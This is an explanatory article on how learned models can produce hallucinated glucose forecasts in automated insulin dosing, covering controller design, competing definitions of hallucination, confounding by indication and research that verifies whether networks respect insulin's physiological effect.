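# Hallucinated predictions in medical AI that sets drug doses

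## How a learned model comes to set a drug dose

In automated drug dosing, a machine calculates how much of a drug a patient should get and delivers it without a person approving each dose. The best-studied case is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, in which a glucose sensor, a computer program and a small pump adjust a person's insulin every few minutes, day and night. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) calls these systems the standard of care for the disease. Work on other drugs is newer. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews software for treatments ranging from minute-by-minute infusions to regimens that last months.

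The programs in commercial insulin systems mostly use equations that engineers wrote. Experimental systems increasingly include a learned model, which is a program whose behavior engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. A learned model can produce a hallucinated prediction, which is a prediction that is unsupported by its inputs or contradicts known physiology, and that comes with no indication of uncertainty. An automated system can give a dose based on that prediction within minutes.

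### Basic terms

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease therefore have to take insulin. Basal insulin is a slow background supply that covers the glucose the liver releases all day, whether or not the person eats. A bolus is a larger single dose, taken for a meal or to bring down a high glucose reading. The meal dose is proportional to the carbohydrate in the meal, so someone who needs one unit for every 10 grams takes 6 units for 60 grams.

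The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Below 70 is hypoglycemia, which in severe cases can cause seizure, coma or death. Above 180 is hyperglycemia, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years. Time in range is the share of the day a person spends between these limits. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 percent of the day (nearly 17 hours) in range and less than 4 percent (under an hour) below it, according to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an experimental insulin system of the same name. Royston and colleagues collect figures from everyday use of commercial systems, where time in range was 61 to 74 percent, depending on the system and the age of its users.

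Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, reaching its peak effect after about 75 minutes and staying in the body for three to five hours, according to Kushner, Bequette and colleagues in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Venugopalan and colleagues allow up to six hours. So at any moment a person is carrying some insulin that has yet to act, which clinicians call insulin on board. A crude estimate assumes that it declines in a straight line. If a dose lasts four hours, 2 units taken an hour ago leave 1.5 units on board. Real absorption follows a curve, but the remaining insulin is tracked in the same way.

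The last term, the correction factor, is how far one unit of insulin should lower a person's glucose. It varies widely between people, and within one person it changes with exercise, illness and growth.

The worked examples all use one invented patient, with a glucose of 120 mg/dL, a target of 120 mg/dL, a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit of insulin and a basal rate of 1 unit an hour. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not a guide to treatment.

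### One five-minute cycle

A cycle starts with a reading from the continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that sits under the skin. The monitor estimates blood glucose about every five minutes and sends the number to the program by radio. The example patient's reading at noon is 120.

The system next predicts where glucose is heading. According to Royston and colleagues, Omnipod 5, a commercial system built around a disposable pump, predicts glucose for the next 60 minutes in every cycle. Some people with diabetes assemble their own open-source systems, which also predict glucose, using the current reading, the insulin on board, the carbohydrate still being digested and the user's own settings.

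Setting an insulin dose from the current glucose reading alone is unreliable because both the sensor and the insulin lag. Kushner and colleagues put the sensor's lag at 10 to 20 minutes and the delay before insulin starts to work at another 15 to 20, after which the insulin keeps working for hours. A dose that fits the noon reading may therefore be wrong for one o'clock, when much of the insulin will be acting. Kushner and colleagues compare the task to cruise control in a car whose accelerator sticks and which has no brakes. An insulin pump can lower glucose but can't raise it; the most it can do is withhold basal insulin and let the liver raise glucose again.

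Then the program computes a dose. The simplest method is the calculation that people with diabetes do by hand:

correction dose = (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

With a reading of 200 and 1.5 units on board, the example patient would need 80 ÷ 40 − 1.5 = 0.5 units. A program that works from a forecast uses the predicted glucose in place of the reading. It usually also leaves out the insulin-on-board term, because a decent forecast already accounts for that insulin.

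Suppose the reading at noon is 120 and the forecast for one o'clock is also 120. The correction is zero, and the pump continues at 1 unit an hour, or about 0.08 units per cycle. If the forecast for one o'clock is instead 200, the correction is 80 ÷ 40, or 2 units. Both units come from the forecast, since the current reading is still 120.

Last, the program sends the pump a command. Omnipod 5 gives very small boluses. GlucOS uses a temporary basal rate, a delivery speed that the pump holds for 30 minutes unless a newer command replaces it. To deliver 2 extra units in half an hour, the pump has to run 4 units an hour faster than usual, so the command for the example patient would be 5 units an hour. By 12:05 the pump has delivered about 0.4 units, a new reading has arrived, and the program repeats the whole calculation. It can cancel only the insulin that is not yet under the skin.

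This happens 288 times a day. Commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still announces meals and, in most of them, also counts the carbohydrates and takes the bolus. Between meals, the loop runs without user input.

### How a controller chooses the dose

The controller is the part of the system that turns measurements or forecasts into a dose. The division above is a very simple controller. Most commercial systems use more elaborate ones, usually based on one of two methods that engineers borrowed from industry.

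PID control (for "proportional, integral, derivative") starts from the error *e*, which is glucose minus target, and adds up three terms:

insulin rate = Kp × *e* + Ki × (sum of *e* over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

The three K's are fixed weights, called gains, which engineers tune to the patient. The proportional term grows with the distance from the target. The integral term grows with the time glucose has spent away from the target, so if glucose stays at 180, the insulin dose keeps rising even though the error remains 60. The derivative term is the closest thing to a forecast in the basic formula. When glucose is 180, it adds insulin if glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute and subtracts insulin if glucose is falling at that rate.

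Plain PID works poorly for insulin because the formula doesn't account for earlier doses. Kushner and colleagues describe a version that adds "insulin feedback". The program estimates the insulin in the body, updating the estimate each cycle from the latest delivery and the estimate's two previous values, and subtracts a multiple of it from the PID total. The pump delivers nothing if the result is negative, and the dose is capped at a maximum. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a controller of this kind in the MiniMed 670G, which in 2016 became the first automated insulin system approved for diabetes care. It adjusts basal insulin every five minutes to bring glucose toward a preset target, such as 120 mg/dL.

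Model predictive control chooses doses by forecasting their effects. In each cycle, the controller searches through possible schedules of future doses, using a model of the patient to predict the glucose curve that would follow each one. It scores the curves and delivers only the first dose of the schedule with the best score. Five minutes later, it searches again with a new reading. Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ, another widely studied system, both use versions of this method.

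The score is a formula that somebody has to choose. One that Kushner and colleagues reproduce, from Roman Hovorka's group at Cambridge, looks four hours ahead in 16 steps of 15 minutes and minimizes

Σ (predicted glucose − desired glucose)² + (1/k) × Σ (change in insulin rate)²

where k sets how aggressive the controller is. The first sum penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes abrupt changes in delivery. A stripped-down example gives the flavor. Say the model predicts that the example patient will reach 200 with no extra insulin, 160 with one extra unit and 120 with two. The squared misses are 6,400, 1,600 and 0. If extra insulin costs 1,000 points times the square of the units, the totals are 6,400, 2,600 and 4,000, and the controller picks one unit. Lower the cost to 500 points and two units win, narrowly.

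In the hand calculation, a person's correction factor supplies the effect of insulin, so the forecast only has to predict where glucose is going. In model predictive control, the model must supply both, because it has to predict what glucose would do under doses that nobody has given yet.

### Three ways to put a learned model in the loop

The most conservative design uses a learned model for the forecast and leaves the dose to ordinary code. The model can be very small. Kushner and colleagues give one of the form

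future glucose = a₀ × glucose now + a₁ × glucose earlier + b × insulin earlier

with a margin of error on top. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce a person's past records. The single weight b is everything this model contains about insulin.

A neural network combines many weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, so it can fit curves that a straight-line formula misses. Nobody can tell from a single weight how the network treats insulin. The 2008 review *A Survey of Insulin-Dependent Diabetes* already had a name for using a neural network as the forecaster inside a predictive controller, "neural predictive control". *A customized artificial pancreas system with neural network based model predictive control* describes a system built for diabetic rats. Its network predicts glucose every five minutes from past glucose, insulin and food, and the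 controller uses the predictions to choose the dose. Kushner and colleagues describe work by Dutta and others in which neural networks instead predict upper and lower bounds on future glucose for the controller to use.

In a more direct design, the learned model takes glucose history and recent insulin as input and outputs the insulin delivery rate itself. There may be no explicit forecast for an engineer to inspect.

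One way to build such a model is to train it to imitate an existing controller. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to approximate the doses set by a working predictive controller, in order to reduce the computation required. Searching through dose schedules is demanding for the chip in a pump, and the network needed about a sixth of the computing, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024), which reports a first trial in people. A later network from this line of work, AIDANET, takes up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for its predecessor (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 2026).

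Other dose-setting networks work with a feedback controller instead of copying one. GlucOS accepts any predictive model that issues a temporary basal rate, and its designers used a neural network that anticipates meals, with a PID controller running beside it. *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (de Farias and Bessa, 2022) puts a small adaptive network inside a feedback formula, so the controller needs neither a model of the patient's glucose nor meal announcements. These systems were still research in 2024, when Venugopalan and colleagues wrote that no current automated insulin system used a deep neural network. Their statement fits the commercial products but, taken literally, not the system in the Virginia trial.

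Another method is reinforcement learning, which trains a program on the consequences of its doses instead of on correct answers. At each step the program receives a description of the patient (the state) and outputs a dose (the action), and some time later it receives a score (the reward). An insulin designer might award one point for every five minutes that glucose is in range and deduct ten for every five minutes below 70. Training makes the program more likely to choose doses that are followed by high total scores. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a dose to every state. Because the total includes effects that appear hours after a dose, Gong and colleagues consider the method useful for long treatments. The program can learn from a simulated patient or from the records of real ones. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a program that was trained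 with a patient model to adjust insulin for type 2 diabetes. Human testing has also begun. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, a copy of a trial registry entry, lists a study that adds a bolus system trained by reinforcement learning to AIDANET.

The remaining design uses a language model and, unlike the others, outputs a sentence. A language model is a learned model fitted to huge amounts of text, and it writes one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. Given a description of the example patient and a predicted glucose of 200, it may write "2 units". It produces the digit by the same process as the words around it. It may first write out the division by 40, or pass it to a calculator program if the developer has attached one, but the basic process requires neither. A person then reads the sentence, or other software extracts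 the number and sends it on.

A voice application can compute a dose with ordinary code and use speech software only to read it aloud, so it does not necessarily use a learned model to set the dose. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* mentions a voice application that could work this way, which managed basal insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. GlucOS includes an AI agent that suggests mealtime doses, and its designers keep that agent separate from the core program that controls the pump.

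Any of the three designs can run with or without a human checkpoint, where a person must approve the dose before the patient gets it. The trials that Rodrigues and colleagues review include both kinds. In some, hospital software recommends insulin doses to physicians, and in others, a closed loop sends the program's dose straight to the pump.

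## What a hallucinated prediction is when the output is a number

Most people know "hallucination" from chatbots, where it means fluent text that is false. A glucose forecast is a number, and researchers disagree about what the word means for a number, or whether to use it at all. The definition matters in practice because a faulty model, a faulty sensor and a badly chosen target can all lead to the same overdose, but each needs a different remedy.

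### From invented text to invented detail

The word "hallucination" entered computing through computer vision. Around 2000, researchers used "face hallucination" for programs that sharpened a small, blurred picture of a face by deliberately adding plausible detail. The word later became a criticism, first of machine translation and then, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, of chatbots that invented facts and citations.

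Researchers often classify hallucinations in text by what the text conflicts with. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine imaging, describes two kinds. A factual hallucination contradicts checkable knowledge, as when a chatbot writes that insulin raises glucose. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the material the model received, as when a chatbot writes 210 mg/dL in its summary of a chart that shows 120. A numerical forecast can likewise conflict with physiology or with the readings that went into it.

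Medical imaging has the most developed theory of hallucination outside text. An MRI scanner collects measurements, and a program computes the picture from them. To shorten the scan, hospitals often collect so few measurements that many different pictures fit them. The program picks one using assumptions about what bodies look like, and a machine-learning program gets those assumptions from its training images.

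Suppose two neighboring pixels have true brightness 9 and 1, and a scanner records only their sum, 10. If the second pixel was usually brighter in the training images, a network may return 2 and 8. These values add up to 10, but the split between them comes entirely from images of other people.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a formula in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*. They divide an image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that the scanner cannot register, called the null space. In the example, the measured part is (5, 5). The null part of the true image is (4, −4), which the scanner cannot register because it leaves the sum of the pixels unchanged. The network's null part is (−3, 3), and subtracting the true null part from it gives the hallucination, (−7, 7). A program that returned 5 and 5 would also be wrong, but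 under this definition it would not be hallucinating, because it added nothing to what the scanner measured.

If noise makes the scanner record 12, the picture will be too bright, whatever the program assumes about bodies. Bhadra and colleagues call this an error, not a hallucination. In their tests, noise in the data produced a false structure with all three of their reconstruction methods. They also trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and ran it on scans of children with epilepsy, where the network itself added false structures.

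Other imaging researchers define hallucination differently. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) excludes blur and small pixel errors, and uses the word only for content that looks meaningful but that the measurements do not support. Xia and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only realistic abnormalities added by the software. If the software erases a real lesion, they call that a general error. That restriction would not suit drug dosing well, because a forecast that leaves out a coming fall in glucose can cause the same overdose as one that adds a meal.

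### When the data allow more than one answer

Like a shortened scan, glucose readings leave out information the prediction needs. The readings up to noon don't determine the one o'clock level, because the patient may or may not eat. If 120 and 200 are both compatible with the readings, they are 80 apart, so any single forecast will miss at least one of them by 40 or more.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for reconstruction problems in general, the worst-case error of any method is at least half the largest distance between two answers that fit the same data. It also proves a limit on programs whose answers are always realistic and always agree with the measurements. If such a program returns one answer, or a tight cluster of them, where the data allow a wide range, it must add a false detail for some patients, however well it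 was trained. The remedy is to collect data that narrow the range. The proofs don't cover glucose forecasting, but the practical advice still applies. Asking the user to announce meals, as hybrid insulin systems do, supplies information that more training on past readings can't.

Average quality can look acceptable even when errors are common. Iagaru and colleagues cite an MRI study in which software-accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5 percent of cases, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8 percent of the sequences.

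Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary (2025) found no definition of hallucination for measurements over time in the literature and proposed two in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models*. A distributional hallucination is a combination of input and output that lies outside the range of the reference data. A relational hallucination breaks a rule that connects the numbers. They illustrate both with a model that should learn addition from pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. If it receives 21 and 22 and returns 43, the combination is far outside the data but obeys the rule. If it receives 1 and 2 and returns 7, it breaks the rule by 4.

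They consider the relational kind more important, since a useful model has to make predictions for cases that its data don't cover. In glucose control, the rule specifies only the direction of insulin's effect. With everything else equal, more insulin should never raise glucose.

### The argument that a hallucination could kill

Venugopalan and colleagues used the word in 2024 to explain why existing insulin systems had avoided deep neural networks. An unchecked "hallucination", they wrote, "could have lethal consequences if it delivers an inappropriate insulin dose". The quotation marks around the word are theirs, and in the same sentence they speak of "mispredictions" as if the two were the same thing. Their argument has three premises:

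1. A neural network can issue a badly wrong prediction that looks like any other.
2. The system turns the prediction into a dose mechanically.
3. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and nobody can take it back out of the body.

If all three hold, a wrong prediction can kill.

The third premise is the most secure, although hypoglycemia is treatable if someone notices it. The second is true of any closed loop by design, but only if nothing intervenes between the prediction and the pump. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "unchecked", and GlucOS places its safeguard at this point.

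The first premise needs evidence, but the paper mostly points out that people can't inspect a network's reasoning. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) later provided some evidence, reporting that several glucose forecasters usually get the direction wrong when background insulin changes.

The conclusion is about what could happen, not how often. It also depends on the direction of the error. A forecast that is too high makes the pump add insulin, which can kill within hours. One that is too low makes the pump withhold insulin, which can also kill, but over days.

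An ordinary programming bug that turned 120 into 200 would also satisfy the premises of the lethality argument, so the argument can't settle what "hallucination" should cover.

### Three definitions

GlucOS implies the broadest definition, under which any confident misprediction is a hallucination. "Confident" can only mean that the output carries no sign of doubt, since a forecasting network doesn't feel confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also defines the word broadly, applying it to text, images, video and audio whenever the output is not fully grounded or verifiable, and sets a probability threshold for detection. A broad definition covers nearly everything that could hurt a patient. Its drawback is that it also counts a forecast of 128 when the true value is 120, and a forecast made wrong by a broken sensor.

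The definition at the other extreme counts only generated text as hallucination, which is close to current usage in pharmacy. In *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 papers and reports, 196 of which discussed harm from inaccurate output. They classify chatbot fabrications as hallucinations and discuss the errors of predictive models mainly as limitations of the data.

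Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, classify failures by type of model. They attribute failures in networks built for one task to distribution shift, which occurs when the patients or conditions in use differ from those in the training data. They add hallucination only for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Their term for the dangerous diabetes case, "glycemic-critical hallucination", refers to fluent generation.

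The text-only definition classifies errors by output format, even when they lead to the same dose. Under it, a chatbot that writes "2 units" of insulin for no good reason has hallucinated, but a network that predicts a glucose level of 200 for no good reason is merely inaccurate, even if the controller then orders the same 2 units.

The working definition for dosing, introduced earlier, falls between these two. Under it, a prediction is hallucinated if it has no indication of uncertainty and either lacks support in its inputs or contradicts known physiology. Research on generated text calls the first kind of error a faithfulness hallucination and the second a factual hallucination.

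An unsupported forecast of 200 is hallucinated even if the patient happens to eat lunch and reaches 200. The imaging definitions would not count this as a hallucination, because they compare the output with the truth. But a dosing system has to set the dose before the outcome is known, so a test that doesn't depend on the outcome is more useful for dosing.

The word "support" is the weak point, because support is a matter of degree. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues need a threshold for both of their definitions, and Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination "a fuzzy concept itself". There is no precise cutoff for glucose either.

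### Why a single number shows no doubt

A person who forecasts 200 can add "probably" or "I'm guessing", but a standard forecasting network outputs only a single number. A forecast of 200 looks the same whether the network was trained on thousands of similar cases or none.

Training makes this worse when the same readings can lead to different outcomes. Suppose that in the training records, the same noon readings led to 120 half the time and to 200 the other half. Engineers commonly train a forecaster to minimize the squared error, which makes 160 its best answer. The average squared error is then 1,600, against 3,200 for either 120 or 200. So the network forecasts a value that the patient never reaches. It would also forecast 160 if all the records had ended there, so the controller orders one unit in both cases. That dose is correct when glucose is reliably heading for 160, but in the divided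 case it is always one unit too much or one unit too little.

A user can test a language model by asking it the same question more than once. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers tend to be incompatible, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. But most forecasting networks return the same number every time they are given the same input, so their consistency is not evidence that the number is right.

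Designers can make the system estimate how uncertain its predictions are. A network can output a range or a set of probabilities, or the system can compare several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. The controller must then use this information, for example by giving less insulin when the range is wide. However, Iagaru and colleagues caution that a poorly calibrated uncertainty estimate can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence result.

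A model without any such addition always meets the condition "no sign of doubt", so whether one of its forecasts is hallucinated depends entirely on the inputs and the physiology.

### The case against the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences, so the word misdescribes the fault and suggests that the machine is conscious. The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects instead that the term makes plain errors sound like quirks of the system. Both objections apply at least as strongly to a model that forecasts glucose levels, which few people would think is conscious.

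Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that a patient produces without recognizing them as false. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps. This fits a network that fills in a meal because one is usual. But people who confabulate typically believe what they say, so the term still carries some of the psychology it was meant to remove. Language researchers also use the word more narrowly. Xia and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain that a confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes when nothing relevant in the input has changed. This definition excludes a false number that a forecaster returns every time.

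"Fabrication" is common in the pharmacy literature and avoids the psychiatric connotation of "hallucination", but it suggests that somebody intended to deceive. "Error" or "misprediction" is better for most purposes because it isn't a metaphor and engineers can measure it in mg/dL. However, neither word distinguishes a forecast that missed by a normal amount from one that had no basis, and an average error score combines the two. "Hallucinated prediction" is awkward and worth using only where that difference matters.

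### Six cases

The example patient from the earlier calculations (glucose 120, target 120, correction factor 40) can serve as a test. In all six cases the system outputs numbers, so none is a hallucination under the text-only definition.

| Case | Any confident misprediction | Working definition | Where prevention has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast noise | Yes | No | Small doses, frequent readings |
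| A predicted meal that never comes | Yes | Yes, unless the inputs pointed to a meal | Meal information, limits on early insulin |
| A forecast that extra insulin raises glucose | Yes | Yes | The model, tested before use |
| A correct calculation from a false reading | Yes | No | The sensor |
| An input altered by an attacker | Yes | Only if the output is out of proportion to the change | Secure data, or limits on the output |
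| An accurate forecast with a bad goal | No | No | The settings and the scoring formula |

A forecast of 128 when glucose would have stayed at 120 is an example of ordinary noise. The controller sets a dose of 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2 units, that the patient does not need. New readings arrive while the pump is still delivering, and the next few cycles correct most of the mistake. If this counted as a hallucination, every forecaster would hallucinate constantly, and the term would be useless for identifying the dangerous ones.

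The missing meal is the hardest case. Suppose the patient eats at noon on nine days out of ten, and the network forecasts 200 at one o'clock. If glucose is already climbing, or if the patient announced lunch and then skipped it, the forecast had support and was simply wrong. If the readings are flat and the patient announced nothing, the predicted meal comes from habit alone, like the split between the two pixels. Habit is decent evidence, and "200 with 90 percent probability, otherwise 120" would summarize it fairly. The number 200 alone is a hallucinated prediction because it leaves out the one day in ten when the patient doesn't eat at noon. More training on the same records won't help much, because they don't contain information about today's lunch.

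The clearest case is a model that reverses the effect of insulin. If it predicts a glucose level of 200 with no extra insulin and 215 with one more unit, it contradicts physiology, and engineers can identify the error without waiting for the actual reading. They can test for it by changing the insulin input and comparing the forecasts, as *PMB-NN* (2026) does with increases of 0.5 to 2 units. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss the error completely because the patient receives only one of the two doses, so the records don't show what the other would have done.

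With a false sensor reading, the monitor reports 200 while the patient's blood glucose is 120. From that reading, the model correctly predicts that glucose will stay at 200, and the controller orders 2 units. This is the closest of the six to a hallucination in the psychiatric sense, because a signal appears without a stimulus. It isn't a hallucination under the working definition, because the model's inputs supported its prediction, which is the same reason Bhadra and colleagues gave for not counting noise in a scan. A better model wouldn't fix the error, but a finger-stick blood test would reveal it.

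An attack can belong on either side. If someone intercepts the sensor's signal and changes 120 to 200, the model again calculates correctly from false data, and the remedy is to secure the connection. A subtler attacker changes the input by an amount that should make no difference, but the output jumps anyway. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows this happening in MRI reconstruction, where changes too small to see made a network add false details to the image. Random noise could also cause errors without an attacker. The worst of 100 noise patterns tested made the network add a dark area that wasn't in the original.

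A glucose forecast that went from 125 to 200 because one reading rose from 120 to 121 would be hallucinated in the same sense. Venugopalan and colleagues consider an attack that needs no access to the device, in which someone serves the user a meal with an amount of carbohydrate calculated to produce readings that mislead the network. Because every reading is genuine, securing the sensor's signal offers no protection, and the defense has to limit the doses the network can set.

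In the last case, somebody has set the target to 60. The model accurately predicts that glucose will stay at 120 without extra insulin. The controller divides the 60-point difference by 40 and orders 1.5 units. The patient's glucose falls to 60, which is hypoglycemia, just as the model would have predicted for that dose. Because the error is in the target, a more accurate model would only make the controller reach 60 more reliably.

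## Why accurate models learn false drug effects

Even without a programming mistake, ordinary training on patient records can produce a model that predicts higher glucose when the insulin dose goes up. People often take insulin because a meal is about to raise their glucose, so the records show glucose rising after insulin is taken. This is confounding by treatment, which epidemiologists call "confounding by indication". Whatever prompts the treatment also affects the outcome, so the treatment appears to cause something it didn't.

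### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

Suppose the example patient starts each lunch at 120 mg/dL and takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. Food acts faster than insulin. After one hour, say, each gram has raised glucose by 2.5 mg/dL, while each unit has lowered it by 10, a quarter of its eventual 40. Three lunches then look like this:

| Carbohydrate | Insulin | Rise from food | Fall from insulin | Glucose after one hour |
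|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 0 units | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 30 g | 3 units | 75 | 30 | 165 |
| 60 g | 6 units | 150 | 60 | 210 |

A model that receives only the insulin dose can fit these records exactly:

forecast = 120 + 15 × insulin

The formula has zero error on all three days, but it predicts that each unit raises glucose by 15, when each unit actually lowers it by 10.

Giving the model the carbohydrate as well doesn't solve the problem, because the patient always takes insulin in the same proportion to food. If the forecast is 120 + a × carbohydrate + b × insulin, any pair of weights with 10a + b = 15 fits perfectly. The true pair is a = 2.5 and b = −10, but a = 1.5 and b = 0 or a = 0.5 and b = +10 would fit the records equally well.

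Now suppose the patient takes 2 units for a snack and then doesn't eat it. Glucose falls to 100 mg/dL, but the insulin-only formula forecasts 150. If that happens once in 100 records and the formula fits the other 99 exactly, its average error is 0.5 mg/dL. Real forecasters are off by 15 mg/dL or more when predicting half an hour ahead, so nobody would notice an error this small.

Automated pumps create the same false association even without a meal. A controller adds insulin when glucose is rising, but the insulin takes time to act, so glucose often keeps rising for a while. The records then show extra insulin followed by higher glucose.

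Such a model forecasts well as long as insulin is given for the usual reasons. It is unreliable for comparing doses, which a predictive controller must do, because no two of the three lunches differ only in insulin.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

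The pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

A neural network was the most accurate model in that project, but the team chose a simpler one. The network had been trained on the same records, and because nobody could interpret its weights, the team couldn't tell whether it contained the asthma rule or others like it.

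The pneumonia models had no data on the intensive care that patients received, while a glucose forecaster has data on the insulin but often not on the meal.

### A proof that more insulin could raise the forecast

*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) checks whether glucose forecasts from neural networks are monotonic, meaning that more insulin, with everything else equal, never raises the forecast. The paper calls a model conformant if it agrees with known physiology.

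In symbols, for a network F with insulin input x, and for any extra amount s between 0 and 0.1 units,

F(…, x, …) ≥ F(…, x + s, …)

for every permitted combination of the other inputs. Trying out patient records one at a time can't establish this, because the next record may break it. Kushner and colleagues used range propagation, which starts from the range in which each input can lie and calculates the range in which the output can lie. To test insulin, they placed two copies of the network side by side. Both copies got the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. They then calculated the largest possible difference between the two forecasts. If that maximum is zero or negative, the network is proven monotonic for that input. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, so the method can reject a sound network, but it can't approve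 a faulty one.

A toy network shows the advantage over spot checks. Let

forecast = glucose − 10 × insulin + 30 × max(0, insulin − 0.5)

where the "max" is the kind of nonlinear step these networks use. Below half a unit, another 0.1 units lowers the forecast by 1 mg/dL. Above half a unit, it raises the forecast by 2. Someone who checks only small background doses will find nothing wrong. Range propagation over doses from 0 to 5 units returns a maximum of +2 and exposes the fault.

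The real networks took the glucose readings and insulin doses of the previous 30 minutes and forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. They had no meal input, because meal records are unreliable. The training data came from an earlier clinical trial, with an average of about 38 days per person (the paper gives the number of people as both 24 and 29). Kushner and colleagues compared three designs:

- M1 was an ordinary network with two layers of eight neurons.
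- M2 kept glucose and insulin apart in the first layer, to imitate the way insulin on board builds up from earlier doses.
- M3 had the same layout as M2, with restrictions on the signs of its weights.

M3 passed, but M1 and M2 failed. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin, about as much as a pump gives in one five-minute step of background delivery, raised the glucose forecast by almost 25 mg/dL. M2 did worst on insulin given 15 minutes before the forecast, where the effect reached 250 mg/dL per unit.

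Kushner and colleagues noted that their search for the worst case might find inputs no patient ever produces. In their first counterexample, glucose fell from 176 to 151 mg/dL, rose back to 176 and fell again within 15 minutes. They repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial data, varying only the insulin, and the worst cases hardly changed. In one of these histories, glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour. M2 forecast a rise to 181, or to 208 with another 0.1 units of insulin.

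The violations were smallest when glucose was above 180 and larger when it was normal or low. In line with the lunch example, Kushner and colleagues suggest this is because people with high glucose often take a correction bolus without eating, so the records contain insulin followed by a fall in glucose. Low readings made up only 6 percent of the data. M1 and M2 sometimes failed at high glucose too.

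None of this was visible in the accuracy scores. The root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 46 mg/dL for M1, 47 for M2 and 46 for M3. The share of forecasts within 20 percent of the true value was 63, 62 and 61 percent. M3's restrictions lowered this share by one or two percentage points and left the root mean square error essentially unchanged. However, these were tiny networks with large errors, and a forecast that glucose would not change had an error of 56 mg/dL. Similar restrictions might reduce a stronger model's accuracy more.

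### Better accuracy from worse records

*The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023) uses records donated by people who had assembled their own automated insulin systems. These records are messier than clinical trial data. They contain about 1.6 million samples from 18 people, covering a combined 19 years.

Emerson and colleagues' deep network forecast glucose five minutes ahead, an interval in which glucose doesn't change much. Its median error was 3.5 mg/dL lower than that of the Hovorka model, a widely used set of physiological equations, and 1.9 mg/dL lower than that of a hybrid network built so that insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrate raises it. The comparison with the Hovorka model somewhat favors the deep network, because they set some of the Hovorka model's parameters from each person's weight and left the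 rest at default values, instead of fitting them to the person's glucose records.

They then used Shapley values, which divide each forecast into contributions from its inputs, to see what the network had learned about insulin. Insulin's total contribution over four hours was slightly positive, at 0.08 ± 0.04 on the study's scale. Insulin appeared to raise glucose sharply within five minutes of a dose, long before it can act. It appeared to lower glucose most at 45 to 55 minutes, as it should, but the effect deteriorated again after two hours. Carbohydrate appeared to lower glucose 95 minutes after a meal, roughly when glucose falls from its post-meal peak.

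The deep network's largest advantage over the Hovorka model, 5.5 mg/dL, was at low glucose, which suggests where some of its extra accuracy came from. People treat a low with 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting sugar and often don't record it, so glucose in the data rises for no visible reason. A model constrained by physiology fails to predict the rise because the sugar isn't in the data. An unconstrained network can learn that glucose rises after a low, regardless of the insulin dose. Its lower error in those records may therefore be a sign that it has learned a false effect of insulin.

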